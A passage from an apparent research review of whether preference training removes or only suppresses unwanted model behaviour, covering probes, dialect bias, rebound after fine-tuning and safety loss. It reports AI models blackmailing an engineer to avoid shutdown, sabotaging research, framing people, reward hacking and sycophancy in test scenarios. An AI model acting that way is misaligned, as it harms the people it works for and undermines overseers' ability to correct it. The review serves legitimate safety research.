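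This is weak evidence about preference training. Chaudhury labels the tuned model as a DPO model but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning. A regression meant to confirm the importance of layer 8 gave it a coefficient of −0.18, meaning larger changes there went with smaller gains. The result is also hard to reconcile with the broad shifts that Yang and colleagues found, although those shifts were small in the earliest layers too. A few directions in the residual stream can carry the combined output of many neurons, so the same effect may appear narrow when measured with one method and widespread when measured with another.

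### Partisan language in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applied similar methods to political opinion. Tam used 190,491 tweets from members of Congress to train a probe to separate Republicans from Democrats based on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93% of the time. Tam then gave this model and its base version 84 unfinished sentences, including political ones such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and non-political ones such as a sentence about cooking steak.

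The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75, compared with only 0.40 for the Instruct model. The base model continued a sentence about abortion with "a right, not a privilege", while the Instruct model generated text describing the topic as complex and offering to summarise the arguments.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state down into a small number of features. Five features seemed to represent political positions, such as attacks on Joe Biden. On these 84 prompts, they appeared occasionally in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Artificially adding two of them made the base model's text more partisan on political prompts, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that RLHF disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

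The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because its probe comes from the Instruct model and, as Tam acknowledges, may not measure partisanship in the base model at all. The Instruct model also used only 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, so its narrower range of scores could reflect a more uniform way of answering. Comparing the spread along unrelated directions would help to check this. The two models also differ by all the training between them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

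The steering results don't show a complete disconnection either. Adding the political features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5 points, while adding the whole partisan direction at the same strength moved it by 12. Tam cites earlier work in which amplifying the whole direction did change the Instruct model's stance. The link between these features and the text may therefore be weaker than in the base model but still present. Tam notes that the scores moved equally in both models, but they had to, because adding the same vector to any internal state changes its score by the same amount.

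The Instruct model's average score on the probe was slightly Republican even though its text was neutral. The feature that contributed most to this lean responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which were more common in the Republican tweets. The probe may therefore be measuring writing style as well as politics.

### Tendencies that grew stronger

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the tendency to follow misleading cues was weaker in base models than in post-trained ones. They gave models from five families multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion or worked examples with wrong answers, and counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested. If post-training only covered up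 what pretraining had built, the tendency should have been at least as strong in the base models.

In four model families, the number of questions on which the base model switched was less than 4% of the number for the finished assistant. These counts exaggerate the difference if base models answer fewer questions correctly. For OLMo 2 7B, Gupta and colleagues also report rates that account for this, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, with its base model switching more often than the assistant. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may have contributed.

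Inside each assistant, the researchers found a direction that separated the cases where it gave in from those where it resisted. Subtracting this direction restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where the assistant had given in, while subtracting a random direction did so in under 5%. The researchers then tested whether the base models' internal states could predict when the assistants would give in. They repeated this test without the cues, because the assistants might simply have given in on harder questions. Including the cues improved the prediction only a little, and the base models' directions hardly resembled the assistants'.

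Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the test used one model's internal states to predict another model's choices. The behavioural difference is stronger evidence. It also complicates the critics' account of pattern continuation, because base models seldom followed even worked examples that contained wrong answers. However, the conversational prompts may have been unfamiliar to base models, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot that allowed reasoning, the directions were much weaker.

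In OLMo 2, the largest change occurred during supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, and the directions at that stage already closely resembled those in the final model. But Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 rose mainly during DPO. Which stage matters most may depend on the data and the kind of pressure a user applies.

Post-training changes how a model represents some concepts more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training left facts stored in the same places but created some new representations of knowledge. The direction for truthfulness barely changed, and researchers could use the base model's version to steer the post-trained model. The direction for refusal did change, and it transferred poorly.

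### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis from *LIMA*, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and alignment selects a format, goes by the name of the superficial alignment hypothesis. It has been hard to test because "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make it precise by measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task:

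$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}.$$

According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model's weights. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that reaches the target score on a task gives an upper limit. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights.

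One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on a test of school mathematics to 72.2%, while unmodified base models scored at most 29.6%. Post-training made high scores even easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best mathematics score, but for the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included training examples for the same test.

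Lambert and others had objected that performance keeps improving with much more training than the hypothesis would suggest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a task may need little information for a good score and far more for an excellent one. This reconciles the findings but weakens the hypothesis. A task that needs extensive training does not refute it, because they set no limit on how long a "short" program can be and claim only that the hypothesis holds for many tasks, not all.

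The results also concern useful abilities, not unwanted behaviours. Half a kilobyte can bring out good mathematics, but a developer's actual post-training can alter billions of weights and may have done more than that. The measure could still help in studying removal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to study how easily people could get unsafe abilities from openly released models. Researchers could also use it to express the relearning baseline described earlier as an amount of information instead of an amount of training.

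### Whether a mask is the right picture

Lin points out that fine-tuning changes the weights that hold a model's knowledge, and also objects that a mask implies a neutral model underneath. Pretraining data already carry the norms, omissions and biases of the people who wrote and selected them. Filters outside the model differ from fine-tuning because an operator can switch them off without retraining. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, has both kinds of political censorship. Filters in the official app block some answers, while other refusals come from the weights. Lin describes the censorship in the weights as neither a detachable mask nor a permanent feature, because independent groups have changed those refusals while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

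Tam's own examples support Lin on this point. The base model called Medicare for All a disaster and diversity programmes a good idea, apparently following whatever each sentence suggested. It could continue a text in many voices and had no single partisan view. But Lin's argument does not refute the critics' main claim. Preference training can produce a different model in which an old behaviour is still easy to bring back, and the fact that the old and new behaviours depend on the same weights doesn't establish how easy it is.

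Much of the evidence that structure survives preference training concerns concepts rather than dispositions. A model needs a concept of toxicity to moderate a forum, explain why a remark is offensive or avoid making one. A disposition to write toxic text also requires a link from that concept to the output, so that the model produces such text in some realistic context. A probe that detects toxic comments after DPO, or distinguishes Republican tweets from Democratic ones, is evidence only that the model has the relevant concept.

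A model with a clearer internal concept of a bad behaviour can be easier to steer away from it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made base models more toxic but also made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts inside them. After the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more toxic text produced less of it.

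The surviving toxic neurons are better evidence of a disposition than probe results are, because activating them makes toxic words more likely. But a model would need some way of producing toxic words just to quote an insult in a novel. None of these studies compares the treated model with one that knows the same words but never had a disposition to use them, so they can't show that a disposition survived.

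## Whether the improvement carries over to new situations

A disposition that survives inside a network matters only if some realistic situation brings it out. Developers can train on only a small part of the situations a model will meet, so RLHF's success depends partly on how far its effects extend to the rest. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages its training data barely covered, which is encouraging. But models have also kept racial biases that no longer show in their open statements, and have refused to help with crimes when asked in chat but committed them in simulated office jobs.

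### Different policies can earn the same reward

RLHF computes both the reward and the KL penalty only on the training prompts. Two models that answer every training prompt identically therefore get the same score, however they behave on other prompts.

Suppose a developer trains a model on chats in which users ask for help with blackmail, and rewards it for declining. The model might learn never to blackmail anyone, or it might learn to decline when a user asks for help with a crime. Either rule earns full reward, and a model that had only learned to seek high scores would pass the training too. If the model is later given control of a company's email account and discovers that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, the narrower rule doesn't apply, because nobody has asked for help with a crime.

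Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created a real example of this ambiguity. They fine-tuned models on about 20 exchanges in which a user correctly gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. Every exchange fit both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". When users later proposed wrong answers, the models tended to confirm those too. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but preference pairs can be ambiguous in the same way.

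The rule a model learns depends on the starting model and on how many training prompts distinguish between the rules. If one prompt in 10,000 did so, only about three of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would favour the broader rule.

The reward model has to generalise as well. It learns from comparisons of particular kinds of response, and its scores for other kinds may be wrong. An improvement can fail to carry over because the training had too few kinds of prompt, because the reward is wrong in the new situation, or because a built-in tendency returns wherever training has not countered it. More prompts would help in the first case but could do harm in the second, since training on them would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

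### Open and covert racial bias

A model can speak respectfully about a group and still judge its members harshly when it recognises them by other signs, such as dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for this in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They adapted the matched-guise test, a method from 1960 in which listeners hear the same passage in two accents and describe the speakers. Since the words are the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects the listener's attitude to the accent. The researchers gave language models text in African American English or Standard American English and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various descriptions of the writer. The models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert biases. However, the models compared were finished commercial and open models that differed in many ways, so the comparison could not show that RLHF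 was the cause.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the preference training themselves and measured bias before and after it. For each personality trait $t$, they calculated an association score from $n$ pairs of tweets with the same meaning:

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p\big(t\mid f(x_i)\big)}{p\big(t\mid f(y_i)\big)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a tweet in African American English, $y_i$ is its Standard American English version, and $f$ is a template that quotes the tweet and ends with "He is". A positive score means the trait is more likely after African American English, and a score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. The researchers averaged the scores over several templates. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with explicit racial terms such as "Black" and "White". They also repeated both tests with occupations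 instead of traits.

Before preference training, Llama 3 8B linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. Plotting association against favourability gives a U-shaped curve, whereas an unbiased model would give a flat line at zero.

Barnhart and colleagues trained the model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. They used three methods: DPO; the related method ORPO, which needs no frozen reference model; and RLOO, which is reinforcement learning with a reward model. ORPO changed the curve somewhat more than the others, but it remained U-shaped under all three. DPO mostly raised the curve without flattening it. The average covert score for traits rose by 0.175, which means the probability of a trait after African American English, relative to the other dialect, increased by about 19%.

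Overt bias was easier to change. The average score for traits fell by 0.365 after DPO, though with much more variation between traits. This was not necessarily an improvement, and in every model the five traits most associated with African Americans were still unfavourable on average. The overt measurements are also noisy because there are few racial terms to test. An earlier version of *Aligning to What?* concluded that RLHF had mostly worsened both kinds of bias or left them much the same, whereas the later version describes the changes as marginal.

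The covert pattern persisted when the researchers trained for three times as long, switched to two other preference datasets, or started from Mistral 7B, whose initial curve had a different shape. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the biases harder to change, cutting the average covert shift from 0.175 to 0.053.

None of these datasets targeted covert bias, so the results don't show that preference training cannot reduce it. Training on them rewards helpful and harmless replies, and a reply can be both without revealing what the model associates with a dialect. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that there was no reason to expect such data to remove the bias completely. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

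One experiment helps narrow down the cause by testing whether the model had simply seen too little African American English. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 74,806 of the preference examples into the dialect. Training on the translations moved the associations further towards African American English but left the overall pattern in place, so more exposure to the dialect was not enough. However, the translation changed only the prompts and responses. The pairs still rewarded the more helpful or harmless reply, and did not reward treating two speakers equally.

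Meta's own post-training, which was far more extensive, changed the covert associations. The curve for Llama 3 Instruct was nearly flat but entirely below zero, so the model now linked nearly every trait more strongly to Standard American English. This counts against the idea that the original pattern was fixed in pretraining, although post-training replaced it with another bias.

A test for dialect bias can also be a poor guide to racial bias in response to photographs. Barnhart and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which accepts images, without training it further. The model linked the most extreme traits to African American English when given only text, but to white people when given photographs of people alongside text in Standard American English.

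### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

Good behaviour in chat doesn't always carry over to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as email or a code editor. This failure is known as context-dependent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model had learned to cheat on its training tasks, safety training with chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

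Anthropic had already seen this problem in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left some situations uncovered, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that these gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

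Their most direct test of this changed the setting of the training chats but kept the users' messages the same. They trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on chats in which users made harmful requests. For some runs, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present, so even the altered chats were not agentic tasks. The model still improved noticeably faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than it did with the unaltered chats. The gain was small, and because the system prompts changed along with the tools, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a modest increase in variety can improve behaviour in a setting the training doesn't include.

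A model trained on scenarios similar to a test can do well on that test and still misbehave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios similar to the three tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the training transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on close copies of the tests did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

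The evidence against the other two possible causes is uneven. In a smaller Claude model, further reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour even without any special preparation. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, this training should have increased it. But the run used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the second hypothesis, that training on coding or other capabilities had contributed.

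A flawed reward may also have contributed. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Claude's RLHF to select transcripts for fine-tuning, the results were worse than when they had a language model check that the assistant had behaved well. They suspect that the preference model was poorly calibrated for judging behaviour in agentic scenarios. If so, adding agentic prompts to the original RLHF would not have been enough, because the preference model would have scored the responses unreliably.

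Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. However, its researchers also wrote new simulated deployments in which an agent's failure could plausibly do harm, and they again found concerning behaviour when they ran models through them. The progress therefore did not extend to every comparable situation, although finding some failures in a broad search doesn't establish how common they are.

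### Training a character

Developers can't anticipate every situation, so some try to give the model a stable character that will guide it in new ones. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be honest and considerate, and hopes these traits will extend to tasks nobody thought of. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

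This is a general judgement in a post about research plans, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But the team investigates Claude's misbehaviour in training and in use, and it has little reason to understate its company's success. The team also made this judgement in December 2026, after the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

Two findings by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that good behaviour can depend on a context as narrow as the name Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI that could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave that AI a different name. The researchers also taught models about Claude's values and then asked open-ended questions about those values. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.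 Some of the training seems to have attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, which the model doesn't always take itself to be.

### Improvements that do carry over

Preference training has also generalised well in several cases. As described earlier, Meta-SecAlign's DPO training helped a model resist injected instructions in agent tasks, and Blank and colleagues' label swap nearly eliminated sycophantic agreement. The training data contained few or no examples of either situation.

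Africa and Mani found that an instruction-tuned model can resist consistency training, a method that makes other models worse. The method teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs or across repeated attempts, using its own answers as targets. In one version, the model writes three answers to a question and then trains on the one it is most confident in. This needs no human labels, but it could strengthen any bad habit the model already has.

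To test this, Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- agreeing with users' wrong answers, as in the exercise about common divisors
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- judging restaurant reviews by a misleading cue, such as whether they mention ambiance
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour more widely

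They then applied five kinds of consistency training, with five runs of each. The table gives the average change in the rate of each behaviour, in percentage points, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Misleading cues | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

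Sycophancy grew sharply in the base model but hardly changed in the Instruct version. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects against sycophancy but has little effect on the other failures. If they are right, the protection extended to a kind of training that Llama's developers had not designed it for.

The protection may not come from preference training, because the two models differ by all of Meta's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. The figures also measure the increase in sycophancy rather than its final level. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the first fine-tuning failed to produce the behaviour, so the Instruct model had already learned to be sycophantic before the consistency training began. If it was highly sycophantic by then, it had little room to get worse. The result is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that finished assistants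 are usually more sycophantic than their base models.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training increases sycophancy because sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Reward hacks varied a great deal, so the training tends to preserve sycophancy and break up reward hacking. In support of this, answers from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. In ten runs on 70B models, however, consistency training raised reward hacking by 23 points on average, so a safety result from a small model may reverse in a larger one.

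Other fixes have kept working after a change of scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. The agents tested their methods on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. For each failure, they tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks.

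For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations of one to five turns. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise, which matches Anthropic's experience with the blackmail test.

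Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the results. The unseen benchmarks matter more for generalisation. The agents were free to use almost any training method, so the study is evidence about post-training as a whole, not RLHF in particular.

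### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test whether a failure comes from training on too few kinds of prompt by adding new kinds, keeping the reward the same, and measuring behaviour in a situation that training still doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with unused tools came close to this. Improvement after adding prompts that resemble the test is much weaker evidence, because the model may learn only to recognise the test.

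Researchers can test for a flawed reward with the opposite experiment, keeping the prompts fixed and changing the reward. Blank and colleagues did this by swapping the labels on the same prompts and pairs of responses, which showed that the preferences themselves caused the sycophancy. It takes less work to have people judge a sample of responses from the new situation and compare their judgments with the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores the bad responses higher, more training will not help until someone corrects it.

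It is harder to show that a tendency is inherent. The behaviour should be present in the base model and should persist in new situations after training with varied prompts and an accurate reward. Sycophancy mostly fails the first condition, since Gupta and colleagues found little of it in four of the five base models they tested.

Blackmail by agents is a mixed case. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in such stories often do. In support of this, they found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour. The tendency to continue a story in the usual way is inherent, but the expectation that an AI in a story will turn to blackmail comes from the particular stories in the training data, which developers can change.

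The clearest experiment would train four versions of one base model, combining narrow or varied prompts with the original or a corrected reward. Researchers would then test all four in a kind of situation that none had trained on. If varied prompts helped under either reward, the original prompts covered too few situations. If only the versions with the corrected reward improved, the original reward was the problem. If all four still misbehaved, an inherent tendency would become more likely, though a developer could always reply that the prompts were not varied enough. For covert bias, the corrected reward would have to favour judging a speaker the same way in either dialect, which none of Barnhart and colleagues' training runs did.

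## Whether later training brings the old behaviour back

Developers often keep training a model after its preference training. For example, a company might adapt a chat model to its customer-service records, or a laboratory might train it further on code. If an unwanted behaviour returns during modest training of this kind, the earlier correction had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Further training on harmless data can certainly undo safety training, sometimes very quickly. Some critics argue that the old behaviour is bound to return because models revert towards what they learned in pretraining, but there is much less evidence for that explanation.

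### The elasticity claim

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use "elasticity" for two tendencies of language models, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution while developers try to change it. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to move back towards that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and the model moves back faster the more alignment training it has had.

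Ji and colleagues treat training as data compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can store it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for one in a thousand. The training loss is the same quantity in different units, so lowering the loss on a dataset means compressing it better. If a model of limited size has to compress several datasets together, it does best overall by favouring the largest. They compare this to a region that puts its resources into a big city before its villages.

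The theorem involves a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$ and an even smaller dataset $D_3$ for later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalised measures of how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. Then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, later fine-tuning should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues liken the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

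### One mixture or successive stages

The theorem assumes a single model trained on all three datasets at once, but real training happens in stages. When a company fine-tunes a model, the gradient comes only from the new data, and the loss does not protect the model's fit to an older dataset, however large that dataset was. The order of the datasets also matters in real training, and combining them removes that order. In the example above, the alignment data would make up about 0.01% of the mixture, yet a short run on such data at the end of training can transform a model's behaviour.

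Even if we accept that a model can be treated as trained on a mixture of its datasets, this doesn't explain a sudden loss of alignment, because adding fine-tuning data a tenth the size of the alignment dataset would shrink the shares of the pretraining and alignment datasets by the same proportion, about one part in 100,000.

The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the normalised measure. Ji and colleagues define it as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but they describe lower values as better. In their proof, both measures rise as $D_3$ grows. Read literally, the theorem implies that a little unrelated data would improve the model's fit to the alignment data.

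Pretraining could still have a lasting influence for some other reason. For example, alignment may change the weights only slightly, and later training may easily undo small changes. But the relative size of the datasets would not establish how far the weights move.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, but the gap varied a lot. On Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the losses for the first two copies were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards for Llama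 2 7B, and 0.254 backwards and 0.257 forwards for Llama 3 8B.

A lower loss when training a model on an earlier copy's answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model is easier to move back towards that copy. If the earlier copy gives plainer answers, they will be easier to predict, and the loss will be lower whatever the model's history. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would help to correct for this. The earlier copy is also a fine-tuned model, so moving back to it is not the same as returning to the pretrained model.

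In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models' own text was positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher share of positive text, but that share fell faster and ended lower. The fall slowed after the initial drop, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained distribution. Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The researchers found similar patterns with safe and unsafe conversations, and when they trained on the negative reviews first.

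Ordinary learning could produce much of this. A model that almost always writes positive reviews gives negative ones a low probability, so its loss on them is high and the first updates are large. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. A pull towards pretraining should bring all the models to about the same level, but the models with the most positive training ended up lowest. Perhaps the longer training taught them more about film reviews in general, which made the negative ones easier to learn.

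The forward and backward tests and the main rebound experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In a follow-up, Ji and colleagues used DPO for the second, opposing stage and still found a rebound. They did not test whether the effects of RLHF itself rebound.

### Traces of earlier training

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation of rebound that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning changes a response's score according to how common the response is in the training data, minus the probability the model already gives it. The score therefore falls for responses that the model favours but that are missing from the data.

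The simplest case has one-token responses, each of which training adjusts separately. Let $s$ be the probability of a good response, $a_i$ and $b_i$ the probabilities of response $i$ among the good and bad responses respectively, and $q_i$ its frequency in the training data. For a small step of training,

$$\Delta s \;\propto\; s(1-s)\Big[\sum_i q_i(a_i-b_i)\;-\;s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2\Big].$$

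The first sum is the driving force, which is positive if the data resemble the model's good responses more than its bad ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. Suppose 90% of responses are good and the bad ones are spread evenly over ten wordings. If the good responses all have the same wording, the rebound force is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten wordings, it is only −0.08.

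The formula implies that a behaviour taught with varied examples should last longer. Huang and colleagues tested this by teaching models to refuse harmful requests, using datasets that ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions, and those taught with narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster, even when compared at the same level of safety.

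The formula for the rebound force has no term for pretraining, so when good and bad responses are equally concentrated, the force pushes towards an even split between them, whatever the base model did. The rebound can restore good behaviour as well as bad. Models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning returned to their original level of alignment after a few steps of training on good data.

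Huang and colleagues also found that training still affects a model after its behaviour has returned to baseline. They trained base models on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until the tone of the models' text was about where it had started, then on positive ones again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models learned in the third. They found the same effect when they swapped the tones, and when they used safety and misalignment data.

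The trace was measurable before the third stage began. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the original positive reviews was −3.000 in the base model. After the reversal, it was −2.893 in the model with 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 in the one with 1,024 steps. The short run's gap from the base model, about 11% in probability per token, may come partly from the negative reviews, which also teach a model how people write about films. The further 2% between the short and long runs is harder to explain that way. The difference between short and long runs was about 12% on safety data, while the trend on misalignment data was noisy.

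Elasticity, the pull towards pretraining, doesn't by itself explain why models that currently behave the same should differ according to their history. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with this pull but not fully explained by it. Their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of base models with limited data, and they tested the theory's predictions without measuring the forces directly.

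A model can pass every behavioural test after a correction and still relearn the fault unusually fast, because the training that built it in leaves a trace. Good training leaves a trace too, so developers can restore good behaviour with less training if it is lost.

### Harmless fine-tuning without a relapse

Training on opposite data can't distinguish a pull towards old behaviour from ordinary learning, because the model can learn the old behaviour directly from the data. Training on harmless data is a fairer test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of which had seen extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI during pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and tracked how often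 the models chose the misaligned action in scenarios with two options.

The rates stayed close to where post-training had left them, whatever the pretraining data, and the researchers found no sign of elasticity. The further training was substantial, using almost a fifth as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning.

However, the new data were unlikely to change the models much. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in earlier stages, and the Python exercises came from the same family of post-training data. The model trained on ordinary pretraining data also had limited room to relapse, since it had chosen the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training and still did so 34% of the time afterwards, even when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The result is evidence against a tendency to revert under any further training, but the experiment could have missed a weaker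 or more selective tendency.

### Accidental loss of safety

Fine-tuning on other harmless data can make chat models much less safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned chat models on 100 random Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

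The rates depended heavily on the training method. The figures above come from updating all the weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the rates were only 2.4% and 4.5% after 100 examples, and 44.8% and 9.1% after 5,000. Training all the weights also cut the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged more than safety.

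Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, found that the damage also depends on the model and the task. They used a judge model to score answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful):

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
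| Summaries of chats | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

Training on the maths problems did the most damage to Qwen3 and the least to Llama. The paper describes all fine-tuning as increasing harmfulness, but the Llama model's scores did not rise after LoRA fine-tuning on chat summaries or maths problems.

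### Why an unrelated task can affect safety

A network has so many weights that an unrelated task should mostly push them in directions that have nothing to do with safety. Springer and colleagues explain how training could damage safety anyway. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. Only a few directions matter much. If $g$ is the initial gradient of the new task and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

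$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg .$$

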